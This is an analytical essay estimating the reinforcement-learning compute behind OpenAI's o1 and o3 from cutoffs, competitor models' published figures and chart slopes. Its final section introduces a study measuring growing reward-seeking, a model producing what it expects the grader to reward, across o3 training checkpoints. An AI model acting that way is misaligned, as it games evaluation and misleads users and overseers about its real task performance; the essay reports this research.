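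The evidence on whether o3 shares a base model with o1 comes mostly from knowledge cutoffs, the dates after which a model's training data contains little or no text. OpenAI's documentation lists 1 October 2023 for o1 and 1 June 2024 for o3. AI Futures Project argues that pre-training sets the cutoff, so two reasoning models with different cutoffs are very unlikely to share a base model. A developer could continue pre-training an old base model on newer text, but the group considers the result effectively a new base model, which is fair when counting compute.

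AI Futures Project pieced together a history of the two versions from cutoffs and prices. Its best guess is that the December o3 was built on GPT-4o, as o1 was, but with a newer version of GPT-4o, longer RL training, or both. The group thinks this o3 was too expensive to sell. In February 2025, OpenAI said it would not release o3 separately. In the group's account, the pre-training of GPT-4.1, a cheaper model, then went well, and OpenAI trained it to reason and released the result in April as o3. The group thought it less likely that the December version came from the much larger GPT-4.5, partly because of press reports and partly because so much training would have been hard to fit into the time available.

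This history explains the two cutoffs, the lower price and The Decoder's report of a smaller model, but it is an inference from a few public facts. If it is right, the released o3 is not a continuation of o1, because RL on a new base model has to start from that model's parameters. What o1 had learned could reach o3 only indirectly, for example by training o3 to imitate solutions that o1 generated.

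If OpenAI did continue from o1, as it had done for o1-ioi, it would also have had to choose whether to include o1's RL compute in o3's total. The choice makes little difference. If the tenfold total included o1's compute, the new training would have used 9 times as much compute as o1's. If the new training alone used 10 times as much, the full total would be 11 times o1's. The two totals differ by 0.04 of an order of magnitude, which is too small to see on the chart.

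### How a tenfold increase divides up

If o3 was a larger model than o1 or had longer rollouts, each rollout would take more compute, so ten times the RL compute would produce fewer than ten times as many rollouts, even if compute is counted the same way for both models.

If model size stays fixed, generating 3.2 times as many rollouts, each 3.2 times as long, takes about 10 times the compute (3.2 × 3.2). In simple RL on checkable problems, each rollout receives one grade, so the model would get only 3.2 times as many grades. If OpenAI also doubled the number of attempts at each problem, those rollouts would cover only 1.6 times as many different problems.

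Longer text also raises the compute per token. If the average token in the longer rollouts took 1.5 times as much compute, ten times the total compute would produce only 10 ÷ (3.2 × 1.5) ≈ 2.1 times as many rollouts.

A change of base model also changes the calculation. The table leaves out the extra compute per token that longer rollouts need, and splits the remaining growth equally between the number of rollouts and their length.

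| o3's active parameters, relative to o1's | Growth in tokens from ten times the compute | Growth in rollouts | Growth in tokens per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 20 times | 4.5 times | 4.5 times |
| The same | 10 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Twice | 5 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| Five times | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |

AI Futures Project estimates that GPT-4.5 is about five times as large as GPT-4o. If o3 had been built on GPT-4.5, ten times the compute would have been enough for only twice as many reinforcement learning tokens as o1 received. If the released o3 was built on a smaller model than o1 was, as the group's main guess and The Decoder's report together suggest, it would have been enough for more than ten times as many.

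## What the charts reveal about absolute compute

OpenAI's charts give only ratios of compute, so to get an amount in FLOP, a reader needs a number from somewhere else.

A logarithmic axis places a run that used C FLOP at log₁₀ C. If every run had used k times as much compute, each would sit at log₁₀ (kC) = log₁₀ C + log₁₀ k, so all the points would shift by the same distance. With k = 1,000, they would move three factors of ten to the right. The shift would be visible on an axis marked with amounts, but OpenAI's axis has none, so the chart would look exactly the same.

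The amounts in the next table are invented, but their ratios match Ord's reading of the livestream chart, so all three rows would produce the same chart.

| Invented case | First o1 point (FLOP) | Last o1 point | Last o3 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10¹⁹ | 10²² | 10²³ |
| Medium | 10²⁰ | 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
| Large | 10²² | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |

The slope of the line doesn't reveal absolute compute, because it only relates accuracy to ratios of compute. If every amount of compute were k times larger, both C and the reference amount C₀ in the formula that Shen and colleagues use for such lines would grow by k, and k would cancel. The heights of the points also reveal little about absolute compute, since developers have reached similar test scores with very different amounts of RL.

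If OpenAI disclosed the compute of any single point, readers could work out the rest by measuring the charts. Without that disclosure, analysts have turned to other companies' reasoning models. They assume that o1 took about as much RL compute as some model with similar scores, and multiply by ten to estimate o3's.

### DeepSeek's R1

R1 is the obvious reference point because it performs about as well as o1. On the 2024 AIME, R1 scored 79.8% in DeepSeek's tests with one attempt per problem, and the December version of o1 scored 79.2%.

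Ege Erdil estimated R1's RL compute for Epoch AI soon after the model's release in January 2025. He assumed 8,000 updates, each using 1,024 questions with 64 attempts per question, and an average of 4,000 tokens per attempt. That makes about 2 trillion tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token and 37 billion active parameters, the total is about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Erdil put the cost at around $1 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and chips that worked as efficiently as in pre-training. As a check, he noted that 2 trillion tokens would have cost $2.2 million at DeepSeek's full price to customers and about $600,000 at its discounted price.

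DeepSeek had not yet published how many questions and attempts it used per update. Erdil took both numbers from the company's earlier work and called them the biggest source of uncertainty in his calculation. He thought it quite plausible that the number of questions was half what he had assumed.

The correction was much larger. In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Its supplementary material gave the training cost for the first time, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*: $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) also gives the size of each training update. The table compares the two sets of figures for R1-Zero, the first and largest part of the RL.

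| R1-Zero | Erdil's estimate | DeepSeek's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Rollouts per update | 65,536 | 512 |
| Rollouts in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Chip-hours | About 500,000, implied by the cost | 101,000 |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | About $1 million | $202,000 |

DeepSeek used about a hundredth as many rollouts as Erdil had assumed. The chip-hours alone rule out his estimate for this phase. Even if the chips had run continuously at the peak speed he used, 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 101,000 chip-hours would yield 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than he estimated.

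The rest of the $294,000 is $82,000 for the later training that turned the base model into R1 and $10,000 for creating the examples it imitated. The total excludes earlier experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on other chips. Some news reports covered even less. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, for instance, says R1 trained for a total of 80 hours on 512 chips. Those 41,000 chip-hours cover only the $82,000 stage, so an anchor based on them would leave out R1-Zero, where most of the RL took place.

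### From chip-hours to FLOP

Converting chip-hours to FLOP requires an assumption about utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer actually gets out of it:

FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation.

Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* uses the same relation to convert FLOP into dollars, with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. R1-Zero and the later R1 stage together took 142,000 chip-hours, which would be 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP at that peak. At 10% utilisation, the total is about 5 × 10²² FLOP, compared with 2.5 × 10²² at 5% and 10²³ at 20%.

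Counting rollouts gives a lower figure. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts averaged 4,000 tokens, as Erdil thought, they took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the chips ran at less than 2% of their peak. The average length was probably higher, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum to 65,536 tokens after update 8,200 and the responses became much longer. An average of 12,000 tokens would bring the total to 1.9 × 10²² FLOP and utilisation to about 5%.

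Such low utilisation is believable. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and used them for 16 updates. The run had 650 of these generation rounds over 198 hours, or about 18 minutes per round. At 50 tokens per second, a rollout of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, and many chips may have been mostly idle while the longest rollouts finished.

R1's RL compute was therefore probably between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, or between a sixtieth and a sixth of Erdil's estimate. His dollar figure was closer, at about three and a half times the published cost of the RL stages, because he greatly overestimated both the number of rollouts and the efficiency of the chips, and the two errors partly cancelled out.

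The new figures also lower R1's ratio of RL compute to pre-training compute, which Epoch AI had put at about 20%. The ratio is now roughly 0.3% to 3% in FLOP and about 5% in chip-hours, since pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours.

### How far R1 can stand in for o1

The main reason to expect a different figure for o1 is its size, because a larger model needs more compute for the same rollouts. Epoch AI thinks o1 is probably larger than R1 because o1 costs much more to run. OpenAI charged about 27 times as much per output token as DeepSeek, but Erdil attributes most of that gap to OpenAI's profit margin, so the prices are weak evidence of how much larger o1 might be.

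Differences in efficiency could make the figure higher or lower. DeepSeek has fewer chips than OpenAI, so it has more reason to economise. But OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023 and may have learned to get more from each rollout.

The two companies may also have trained on different problems. DeepSeek's researchers say they had very little RL data for software engineering and expected the next version to improve there. If OpenAI trained o1 more heavily on software engineering, it could have used a lot of compute that doesn't show up in a mathematics score.

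A model that learned from another reasoning model's outputs would be a poor anchor, because part of its ability would come from the other developer's compute. This is less of a concern for R1 than for some other models. Its base model's training data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and OpenAI showed users o1's answers without the full chain of thought.

### Nvidia's and Microsoft's models

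According to Nvidia's technical report, *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), reasoning RL for the largest Llama-Nemotron model, the 253-billion-parameter Ultra, took about 140,000 H100 GPU-hours. Nvidia used 576 H100s, so the run lasted about ten days.

Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's RL run used 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 30% utilisation. That is less than 1% of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used to pre-train the original model, Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI based the 30% on large-scale training in general and cautioned that RL might differ. DeepSeek's figures suggest that utilisation in RL can be much lower. At 5%, Nvidia's run would have used 2.5 × 10²² FLOP.

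Epoch AI's May 2025 figures implied that R1's RL used about four times as much compute as Nvidia's. DeepSeek later reported 142,000 chip-hours, almost the same as Nvidia's 140,000, and the chips have practically the same peak speed at 16-bit precision. The apparent difference came mostly from the assumptions behind the estimates.

But Nvidia's model had already learned to reason before this stage. Nvidia first fine-tuned it on a dataset that included nearly 4 million worked examples with reasoning, and used R1 to write many of the solutions. Nvidia's researchers say that this fine-tuning could bring Ultra close to R1 but not past it, so they used RL to go further. The 140,000 hours therefore cover the last part of the model's improvement, and they went mainly into scientific reasoning, whereas OpenAI's chart tracks competition mathematics. OpenAI had no R1 solutions to train on when it made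 o1, so it may have needed much more RL to reach the same level.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is a more extreme case. It has 14 billion parameters, and its RL stage had 90 updates, each using 64 problems with 8 attempts per problem, for a total of about 46,000 rollouts. Epoch AI assumed 10,000 tokens per rollout, which gives 460 million tokens. Epoch used 6 FLOP per parameter per token here and got about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of pre-training compute. Using 8 would raise the result to about 5 × 10¹⁹. Even at 5% utilisation, the chips would have cost only a few hundred dollars.

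Before this stage, Microsoft had trained the model on reasoning data from o3-mini, an OpenAI model. Using Phi-4-reasoning as an anchor for o1 would therefore be circular, because some of the Microsoft model's ability came from OpenAI's compute.

OpenAI's chart is also hard to reconcile with o3 having used as little as 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In that case, the first o1 point would represent 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. By Ord's reading, accuracy rises by about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, so OpenAI would have had to achieve the first such gain by the time it had used 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. With a model as small as Microsoft's and rollouts of 10,000 tokens, that would be enough for about 360 rollouts, fewer than DeepSeek used for one update, and a larger model would allow even fewer.

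This check rules out only the very lowest amounts of compute. If o3 used 10²³ FLOP, the same point on the o1 curve would represent 10²⁰ FLOP. With that much compute, a model with 100 billion active parameters could produce 12,500 rollouts of 10,000 tokens, or more if its early rollouts were shorter. That is a small amount of training for such a large gain, but it isn't impossible.

### Amodei's dollar figures

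In January 2025, between the announcement of o3 and its release, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that all companies were spending little on the RL stage. He wrote that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains," and that companies were working to raise this spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

Nothing in Amodei's essay supports reading $0.1 million as o1 and $1 million as o3, although the two amounts also differ by a factor of ten. The essay doesn't mention o3. Epoch AI wasn't sure whether Amodei had a particular model in mind or was giving a general hypothetical. It also pointed out that his view of other companies' spending was presumably a guess informed by Anthropic's own data. The hypothetical reading seems more likely, because earlier in the essay Amodei explains scaling with similar,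 openly invented figures, such as a $1 million model that might solve 20% of some set of coding tasks and a $10 million model that might solve 40%.

Still, Amodei had the scale about right for R1, whose RL stages cost $284,000 by DeepSeek's account. He also wrote that R1 and o1 "appear to be at similar scale with similar results", which anyone using R1 to estimate o1's compute has to assume. His opinion is worth something because he had run RL on large models himself, but he had no more access to OpenAI's records than other outsiders.

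DeepSeek's pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $6 million, which gives a rough rate of 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At that rate, $0.1 million would buy 5 × 10²² FLOP and $1 million would buy 5 × 10²³. But chips do less useful work per hour in RL. At 10% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the same money would buy about a third as much compute.

### Candidate values for o3

The table treats each anchor as o1's RL compute and multiplies it by ten to estimate o3's. The last column compares the result with 10²⁵ FLOP, which Ord, citing Epoch AI, gives as the approximate pre-training compute for models such as o3.

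| Anchor | Taken as o1's RL compute (FLOP) | Implied RL compute for o3 (FLOP) | Relative to pre-training of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, Erdil's estimate | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 60% |
| R1, from DeepSeek's published figures | 10²² to 10²³ | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 1% to 10% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, at 5% to 30% utilisation | 2.5 × 10²² to 1.5 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5% to 15% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10²⁰ | 0.004% |
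| Amodei's $0.1 million | 5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Amodei's $1 million | 5 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 50% |

DeepSeek's own figures have replaced the first row, and the Phi-4-reasoning row is too low to fit the chart. The remaining rows run from 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a factor of 50. The amount nearest the middle is about 10²⁴ FLOP, or a tenth of pre-training compute. That is a reasonable guess for o3, but an error of a factor of ten in either direction would not be surprising. One reason the true figure might be higher is the size of OpenAI's models.

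The anchors agree better in dollars. At $2 per chip-hour, the RL for R1 and the RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra each cost about $280,000, and ten times that would be $2.8 million. In an Epoch AI essay, Matthew Barnett compared Erdil's figure of $1 million for R1 with the tens of millions that leading companies often spent on pre-training one model. Amodei said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

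Patel and AJ wrote in June 2025 that the compute going into RL was still in the range of tens of thousands of chips that year, which allows for a higher figure. A company running 20,000 H100s for 30 days at 10% utilisation would get about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at the top of the remaining range, for about $29 million. Their remark concerned the industry as a whole, and the 30 days are only an illustration, so this is better evidence of how much compute a company could have used by mid-2025 than of how much OpenAI had used on o3.

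All of these values are well below the total compute of the largest training runs, which Epoch AI put at more than 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2025. RL compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for o3 would be a factor of 20 below that figure, and 10²³ FLOP would be a factor of 1,000 below it. Epoch AI concluded that the RL compute of o1, and most likely of o3, was still smaller than the total compute of the largest training runs, but probably not by many orders of magnitude. For the second part of that conclusion, it relied on R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra as examples of RL compute above 10²³ FLOP. R1's RL compute now appears to be at or below that level, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra's exceeds it only if utilisation was above about 20%. Epoch AI's conclusion may still be right, but it has less support than it did in May 2025.

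### What ten times the RL does to the total

The absolute amounts matter because they determine how expensive the increase was. If pre-training takes 1 unit of compute and o1's RL takes r units, then o1's total is 1 + r. If o3 has the same amount of pre-training and ten times the RL, its total is 1 + 10r. The total therefore grows by a factor of

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

| o1's RL relative to pre-training (r) | o1's total | o3's total | Growth in total compute |
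|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |

OpenAI's claim would be true in every row. The tenfold increase barely raises the model's total compute in the first row, but raises it more than fivefold in the last. As r grows further, the factor approaches 10, because pre-training becomes a negligible part of the total.

The anchors suggest that o1 was near the top of the table, where r is small. If pre-training took 10²⁵ FLOP, DeepSeek's figures give an r of 0.001 to 0.01, so total compute would have grown by between 1% and 9% from o1 to o3. Even Amodei's figure of $1 million gives an r of 0.05, so total compute would have grown by only 43%.

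The value of r depends on the unit, though. For R1, it is about 0.05 in chip-hours but between 0.003 and 0.03 in FLOP, because the chips ran less efficiently during RL. If o1's ratio in chip-hours was the same as R1's, a tenfold increase in RL would have raised the total bill by 43%, even if total FLOP rose by less than 10%. A company would use the bill to decide whether it could afford another increase.

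The formula also assumes that the two models used equal pre-training compute. If o3's base model took p times as much as o1's, the factor becomes (p + 10r) / (1 + r). With r at 0.01 and p at 0.5, the factor is about 0.6, so o3 would have used less training compute overall than o1 despite using ten times the RL compute. This is possible, since the released o3 may have been built on a smaller model than o1 was.

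### Later estimates, and what would settle the amount

A later commenter on the LessWrong post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* faced the same lack of data. The commenter wanted to relate OpenAI's training compute to the length of task its models could complete, but Epoch AI's data had no training compute estimates for reasoning models. The commenter asked o3 to guess the figures for OpenAI's models, but warned that "this doesn't really make sense!" A language model has no record of the compute used to train it, so o3's guesses can't serve as a reference point for absolute compute.

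In November 2025, Ord wrote that people widely believed o3's RL still used much less compute than pre-training, but gave no estimate in FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* provides an indirect upper limit on o3's RL compute. It argues that OpenAI couldn't readily scale post-training, the stages after pre-training that include RL, to the level of GPT-4.5's training compute at the time. If that was true for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it was presumably also true for o3 a few months earlier. But this is Epoch AI's inference about OpenAI's constraints, and the limit is so high that every value in the table of candidates is below it.

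OpenAI could settle the matter by giving the FLOP for any one point on the livestream chart and saying what the figure included. Chip-hours would be nearly as good, but without the utilisation they would leave an uncertainty of perhaps a factor of four. Outsiders could also make an independent calculation from the number of active parameters, the number of rollouts and their average length. Such details can change an estimate greatly. The number of rollouts per update that DeepSeek disclosed was alone enough to reduce that part of Erdil's calculation by a factor of more than 100.

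A chart of RL and pre-training drawn to the same scale would also help, since it would show r. The schematic bars in Dan Roberts's talk, which the investment firm Sequoia Capital posted as *9 Years to AGI?* (2025), can't be used to measure r. According to the transcript in Roger's Note, he said that OpenAI's press team had blacked out everything on his slide about the company's plans. Outsiders would also need to know the pre-training compute of o1's base model to convert r into an amount in FLOP. The 10²⁵ figure used for it in these comparisons is an outside estimate.

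## How much ability the increase bought

OpenAI's charts omit absolute compute, but they still show how much accuracy rose with each tenfold increase. Ord used these slopes to argue that scaling up RL compute improves ability much less than scaling up inference compute by the same factor. His readings imply that the step from o1 to o3 raised AIME accuracy by about 15 percentage points, or four to five questions out of 30.

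### Points of accuracy per factor of ten

Ord compares the two o1 plots from September 2024, each covering a hundredfold increase in compute. By his readings, each tenfold increase adds 16.5 points for RL and 30 points for inference. The livestream chart of o1 and o3 gives a second measurement for RL of 15.5 points.

The last column of the table shows how much compute would have to grow to raise accuracy from 20% to 80%. At 16.5 points per factor of ten, for example, the 60-point gain takes 60 ÷ 16.5 ≈ 3.6 factors of ten.

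| Chart | Growth in compute | Accuracy, as Ord reads it | Points per factor of ten | Growth needed for 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | 4,300 times |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | 7,400 times |
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 | 100 times |

Ord treats the RL slope as exactly half the inference slope, which means RL compute must grow by a factor of 10,000. That rounding is fair for numbers he read off a plot, but lowering the RL slope from 16.5 points to 15 more than doubles the growth needed.

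If the RL slope is half the inference slope, RL compute has to grow by the square of the inference multiple to produce the same gain. Matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the RL compute, and ten times the RL compute would produce about the same gain as 3.2 times the inference compute.

The inference slope seems fairly typical. Ord finds nearly the same one for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on another AIME exam, and for several families of OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1. He acknowledges that some combinations of model and test level off below 80% or improve more slowly. In one of OpenAI's own results, for example, taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score from 74% to 83%, only about 5 points per tenfold increase in inference. The amount of inference that matches a given increase in RL therefore depends on how a developer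 uses the extra inference and how much room is left to improve.

### The check against finished models

As far as Ord knows, OpenAI has published RL training curves only for the AIME, but it has compared finished models at different amounts of thinking. If ten times the RL has the same effect as 3.2 times the inference, o3 should match o1 with about a third of the tokens. Ord measured the distance between the two models' curves and found a factor of about three.

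This agreement supports his estimate, but it could have other causes. The charts in OpenAI's release post that compare o1 with o3 plot accuracy against estimated running cost, not tokens. If each token from o3 was cheaper to produce, part of the saving came from that and not from better reasoning.

The training charts may also include gains from longer reasoning, since OpenAI hasn't said whether it held reasoning length constant. If the model wrote more as training went on, some of the 15 points per tenfold increase in training compute came from additional inference, and the gain at a fixed length was smaller. A comparison of o1 and o3 at equal length would then exclude the gain from longer reasoning, so the two estimates shouldn't agree as closely as they do.

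The increase was probably good value for OpenAI, even if Ord is right that ten times the RL compute helps only about as much as letting the model think three times as long. In his illustration, the extra RL raises total training compute by about 9%, and OpenAI pays for that once. Letting o1 think three times as long would have tripled the cost of every answer.

### From slopes to a GPT-sized step

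Ord then estimates how much RL would match one of the big steps in OpenAI's earlier GPT series. His calculation has three parts:

1. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before.
2. Two earlier analyses, by Andy Jones in 2021 and by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson in 2023, suggest that it takes about 1,000 times the inference to match 100 times the training.
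3. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference. A factor of 1,000 is three factors of ten, so RL needs six, or a 1,000,000-fold increase.

The result is very sensitive to the exchange rates, because they multiply the exponent. With the slope of 16.5 points from the o1 plot, the third part gives about 280,000 instead of 1,000,000. If multiplying inference compute helped as much as multiplying pre-training compute by the same factor, the answer would be 10,000. The second part comes from outside the o1 and o3 data, and Jones studied board games. The third depends on one company's results in one mathematics competition. The calculation makes it plausible that RL improves general ability more slowly than pre-training did, but the figure of a million could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

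Ord thought the shallow slope fitted his argument in an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). There he estimated that an hour of RL gives a model between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as an hour of pre-training. In simple RL, a right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information about a rollout that may be 10,000 tokens long, whereas pre-training corrects the model at every token.

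A commenter whom Ord addressed only as Jacob pointed out that a constant inefficiency can't make a slope shallower. Suppose pre-training adds 30 points per factor of ten, and RL always needs 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. On a logarithmic axis, the RL line would lie four factors of ten further to the right, but it would still rise by 30 points per factor of ten. The slope would be shallower only if the inefficiency grew as training continued.

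Ord agreed that his explanation did not account for the growing inefficiency, and suggested that longer rollouts could. DeepSeek's chart for R1 shows rollouts lengthening steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over about 8,000 training steps. If the compute per step grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A developer who uses 100 times the compute then gets only 10 times as many steps. If accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time the number of steps grows tenfold, it rises by only half that amount each time compute grows tenfold.

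This would explain a slope half as steep as that of pre-training. Ord's calculation implies a slope only a third as steep, because a GPT-sized step takes 100 times the compute (two factors of ten) in pre-training and 1,000,000 times (six) in RL. He wasn't sure of the calculation, and OpenAI hasn't published how o1's rollouts changed. Jacob expected developers to make the slope somewhat steeper by spending more on new training problems. He guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many factors of ten as pre-training, so a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute.

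### RL and the limit of useful thinking

Another objection is that Ord compares RL with inference only over a range where both still help. Extra inference eventually stops improving a model's answers, and RL may raise the level of performance at which that happens. In that case, no amount of extra inference would allow an earlier model to match o3's best results.

Ord accepts that RL has this effect and thinks it accounts for most of the benefit. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, the reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. At the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only modestly better. But it could use chains of thought about 30 times as long well, and most of its improvement came from the extra length. He concludes that a developer who wants this improvement has to pay for RL once and for the longer answers each time the model is used.

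Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, agrees with much of this. It says RL lets models complete tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference, largely by making longer outputs productive. For tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, it finds that adding inference often costs less than adding RL.

Epoch AI disagrees about how long the higher running costs last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of only about three in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, though it warns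 that benchmarks may overstate the ability of the smaller models behind some of these savings.

The 15-point estimate may therefore leave out some of the ability gained from the extra reinforcement learning. It reflects accuracy at the amounts of thinking OpenAI used for the charts, not the highest accuracy each model could reach with more thinking.

### RL experiments with published compute

Epoch AI also doubts the slopes themselves, because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and outsiders don't know the details behind them. The missing numbers matter less than the small number of points, because a slope needs only ratios, and the labelled version of the o1 plots confirms that they span a factor of 100 in compute. The two RL slopes agree closely, but both come partly from o1, so they aren't fully independent.

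Epoch AI's more important argument is that better training methods can make the slope steeper. It cites *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare RL methods. Most of the researchers worked at Meta or had done so during the study. In their introduction, they too interpret OpenAI's announcement as a more than tenfold increase in RL compute.

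Khatri and colleagues mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In the standard setup, each update used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 768 rollouts. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and tested the model on them every 100 updates, with 16 attempts per problem. They first tried individual design choices in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL and used runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to test the effect of removing each choice.

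They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^s).

R is the share of attempts that are correct after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s determines how steep the rise is. The fits normally leave out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when accuracy is often less regular.

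The longest run on the small model took 100,000 GPU-hours. Using only the data from the first 50,000, the researchers estimated a ceiling of 64.5% and a steepness of 1.70, and the rest of the run closely followed the predicted curve. They also tried a power law, which researchers usually fit to pre-training. It fit the same data well but predicted that the model would eventually reach 100%, although the real curve was levelling off near 65%.

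With the steepness of 1.70, the value of a tenfold increase depends heavily on when it comes:

| RL compute | Share of the total gain reached | Added by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| M ÷ 10 | 2% | – |
| M | 50% | 48 percentage points |
| 10 × M | 98% | 48 percentage points |
| 100 × M | Nearly 100% | 2 percentage points |

OpenAI's line rises much more gradually. A curve of the same shape that runs from 0% to 100% and passes through Ord's two end points for the livestream chart has a steepness of only about 0.33. This difference is a reason not to treat 15 points per factor of ten as a general property of RL. It doesn't prove Meta's methods were five times as efficient, because Khatri and colleagues tested their model on problems of the same kind as the training problems and excluded the earliest stage, while OpenAI tested on a competition and plotted points down to one ten-thousandth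 of o3's compute.

The study shows that the training method can matter as much as the amount of compute. Computing the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. The original baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so more compute would not have helped it. Some methods looked better in short runs but did worse in long ones. Shorter rollouts, for instance, sped up early progress but lowered the ceiling. Shortening rollouts to improve the slope, as the exchange between Ord and Jacob might suggest, could therefore reduce the final result.

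Epoch AI reports that ScaleRL's slope is more than twice that of DeepSeek's GRPO, but cautions that the experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3. Still, if Ord's estimated slope doubled to 31 points per tenfold increase in compute, scaling RL would be about as effective as scaling inference. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would then take about 90 times the RL compute instead of 10,000, and a gain equivalent to one GPT generation would take about 1,000 times instead of 1,000,000.

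Epoch AI thinks such progress is likely, partly because OpenAI had little reason to economise while RL was a small share of its training costs. It also expects better and more varied training problems to have helped. This is a good argument against applying Ord's slope to later models, but it doesn't show that he measured the slope of o1 and o3 incorrectly.

### What else changed between o1 and o3

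To isolate the effect of compute, a developer would run RL twice from the same base model, with the same problems and algorithm, using ten times as much compute in one run. OpenAI's two models also differ in their algorithms, their use of tools and perhaps their base models. Some of the released o3's training may also have gone into handling images.

The choice of base model could matter a lot. Khatri and colleagues also applied ScaleRL to a larger Meta model, Llama 4 Scout, which outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much RL compute.

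These differences could make the effect of compute look larger or smaller than it was. If o3's improved methods needed only half as much compute to reach any given score, ten times the compute would have been equivalent to 20 times with o1's methods, and a 15.5-point gain would correspond to only about 12 points per factor of ten. If instead half of o3's RL compute went into tools, images and other skills that don't help with the AIME, the useful increase would have been fivefold, and the same gain would correspond to about 22 points per factor of ten.

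This problem affects Ord's overall slope less than the value of the last step, because three of the four tenfold increases on the livestream chart are within o1. If the o1 points come from one training run, they are close to a controlled comparison. The final tenfold increase, the one OpenAI advertised, is the step from o1 to o3.

The AIME is also a small and narrow test. A model with an 80% chance of solving each question would have a standard error of about 7 points on a single pass through 30 questions. Averaging over many passes reduces this error, but the result can still depend on which 30 questions the organisers chose. Ord reads o3's score as about 88%, so another gain of 15.5 points would take it past 100%. The next tenfold increase in compute must therefore add fewer points, even if the model keeps improving at harder mathematics.

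Other tests may give a different impression of the improvement from o1 to o3. On Codeforces, an early o3 was rated more than 1,000 points above o1, but there is no obvious way to convert that into AIME points. The public evidence supports a gain of very roughly 15 points in competition mathematics, from a set of changes of which the increase in RL compute was probably a major one.

### A growing tendency to side with the grader

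More RL can also change a model in ways that accuracy doesn't reveal. Training might teach a model to follow the user's request, or to produce whatever it expects the grader to reward. On an AIME problem, both can lead to the same correct answer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research call the second tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They measured it in four saved copies of o3 from successive stages of one RL run, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

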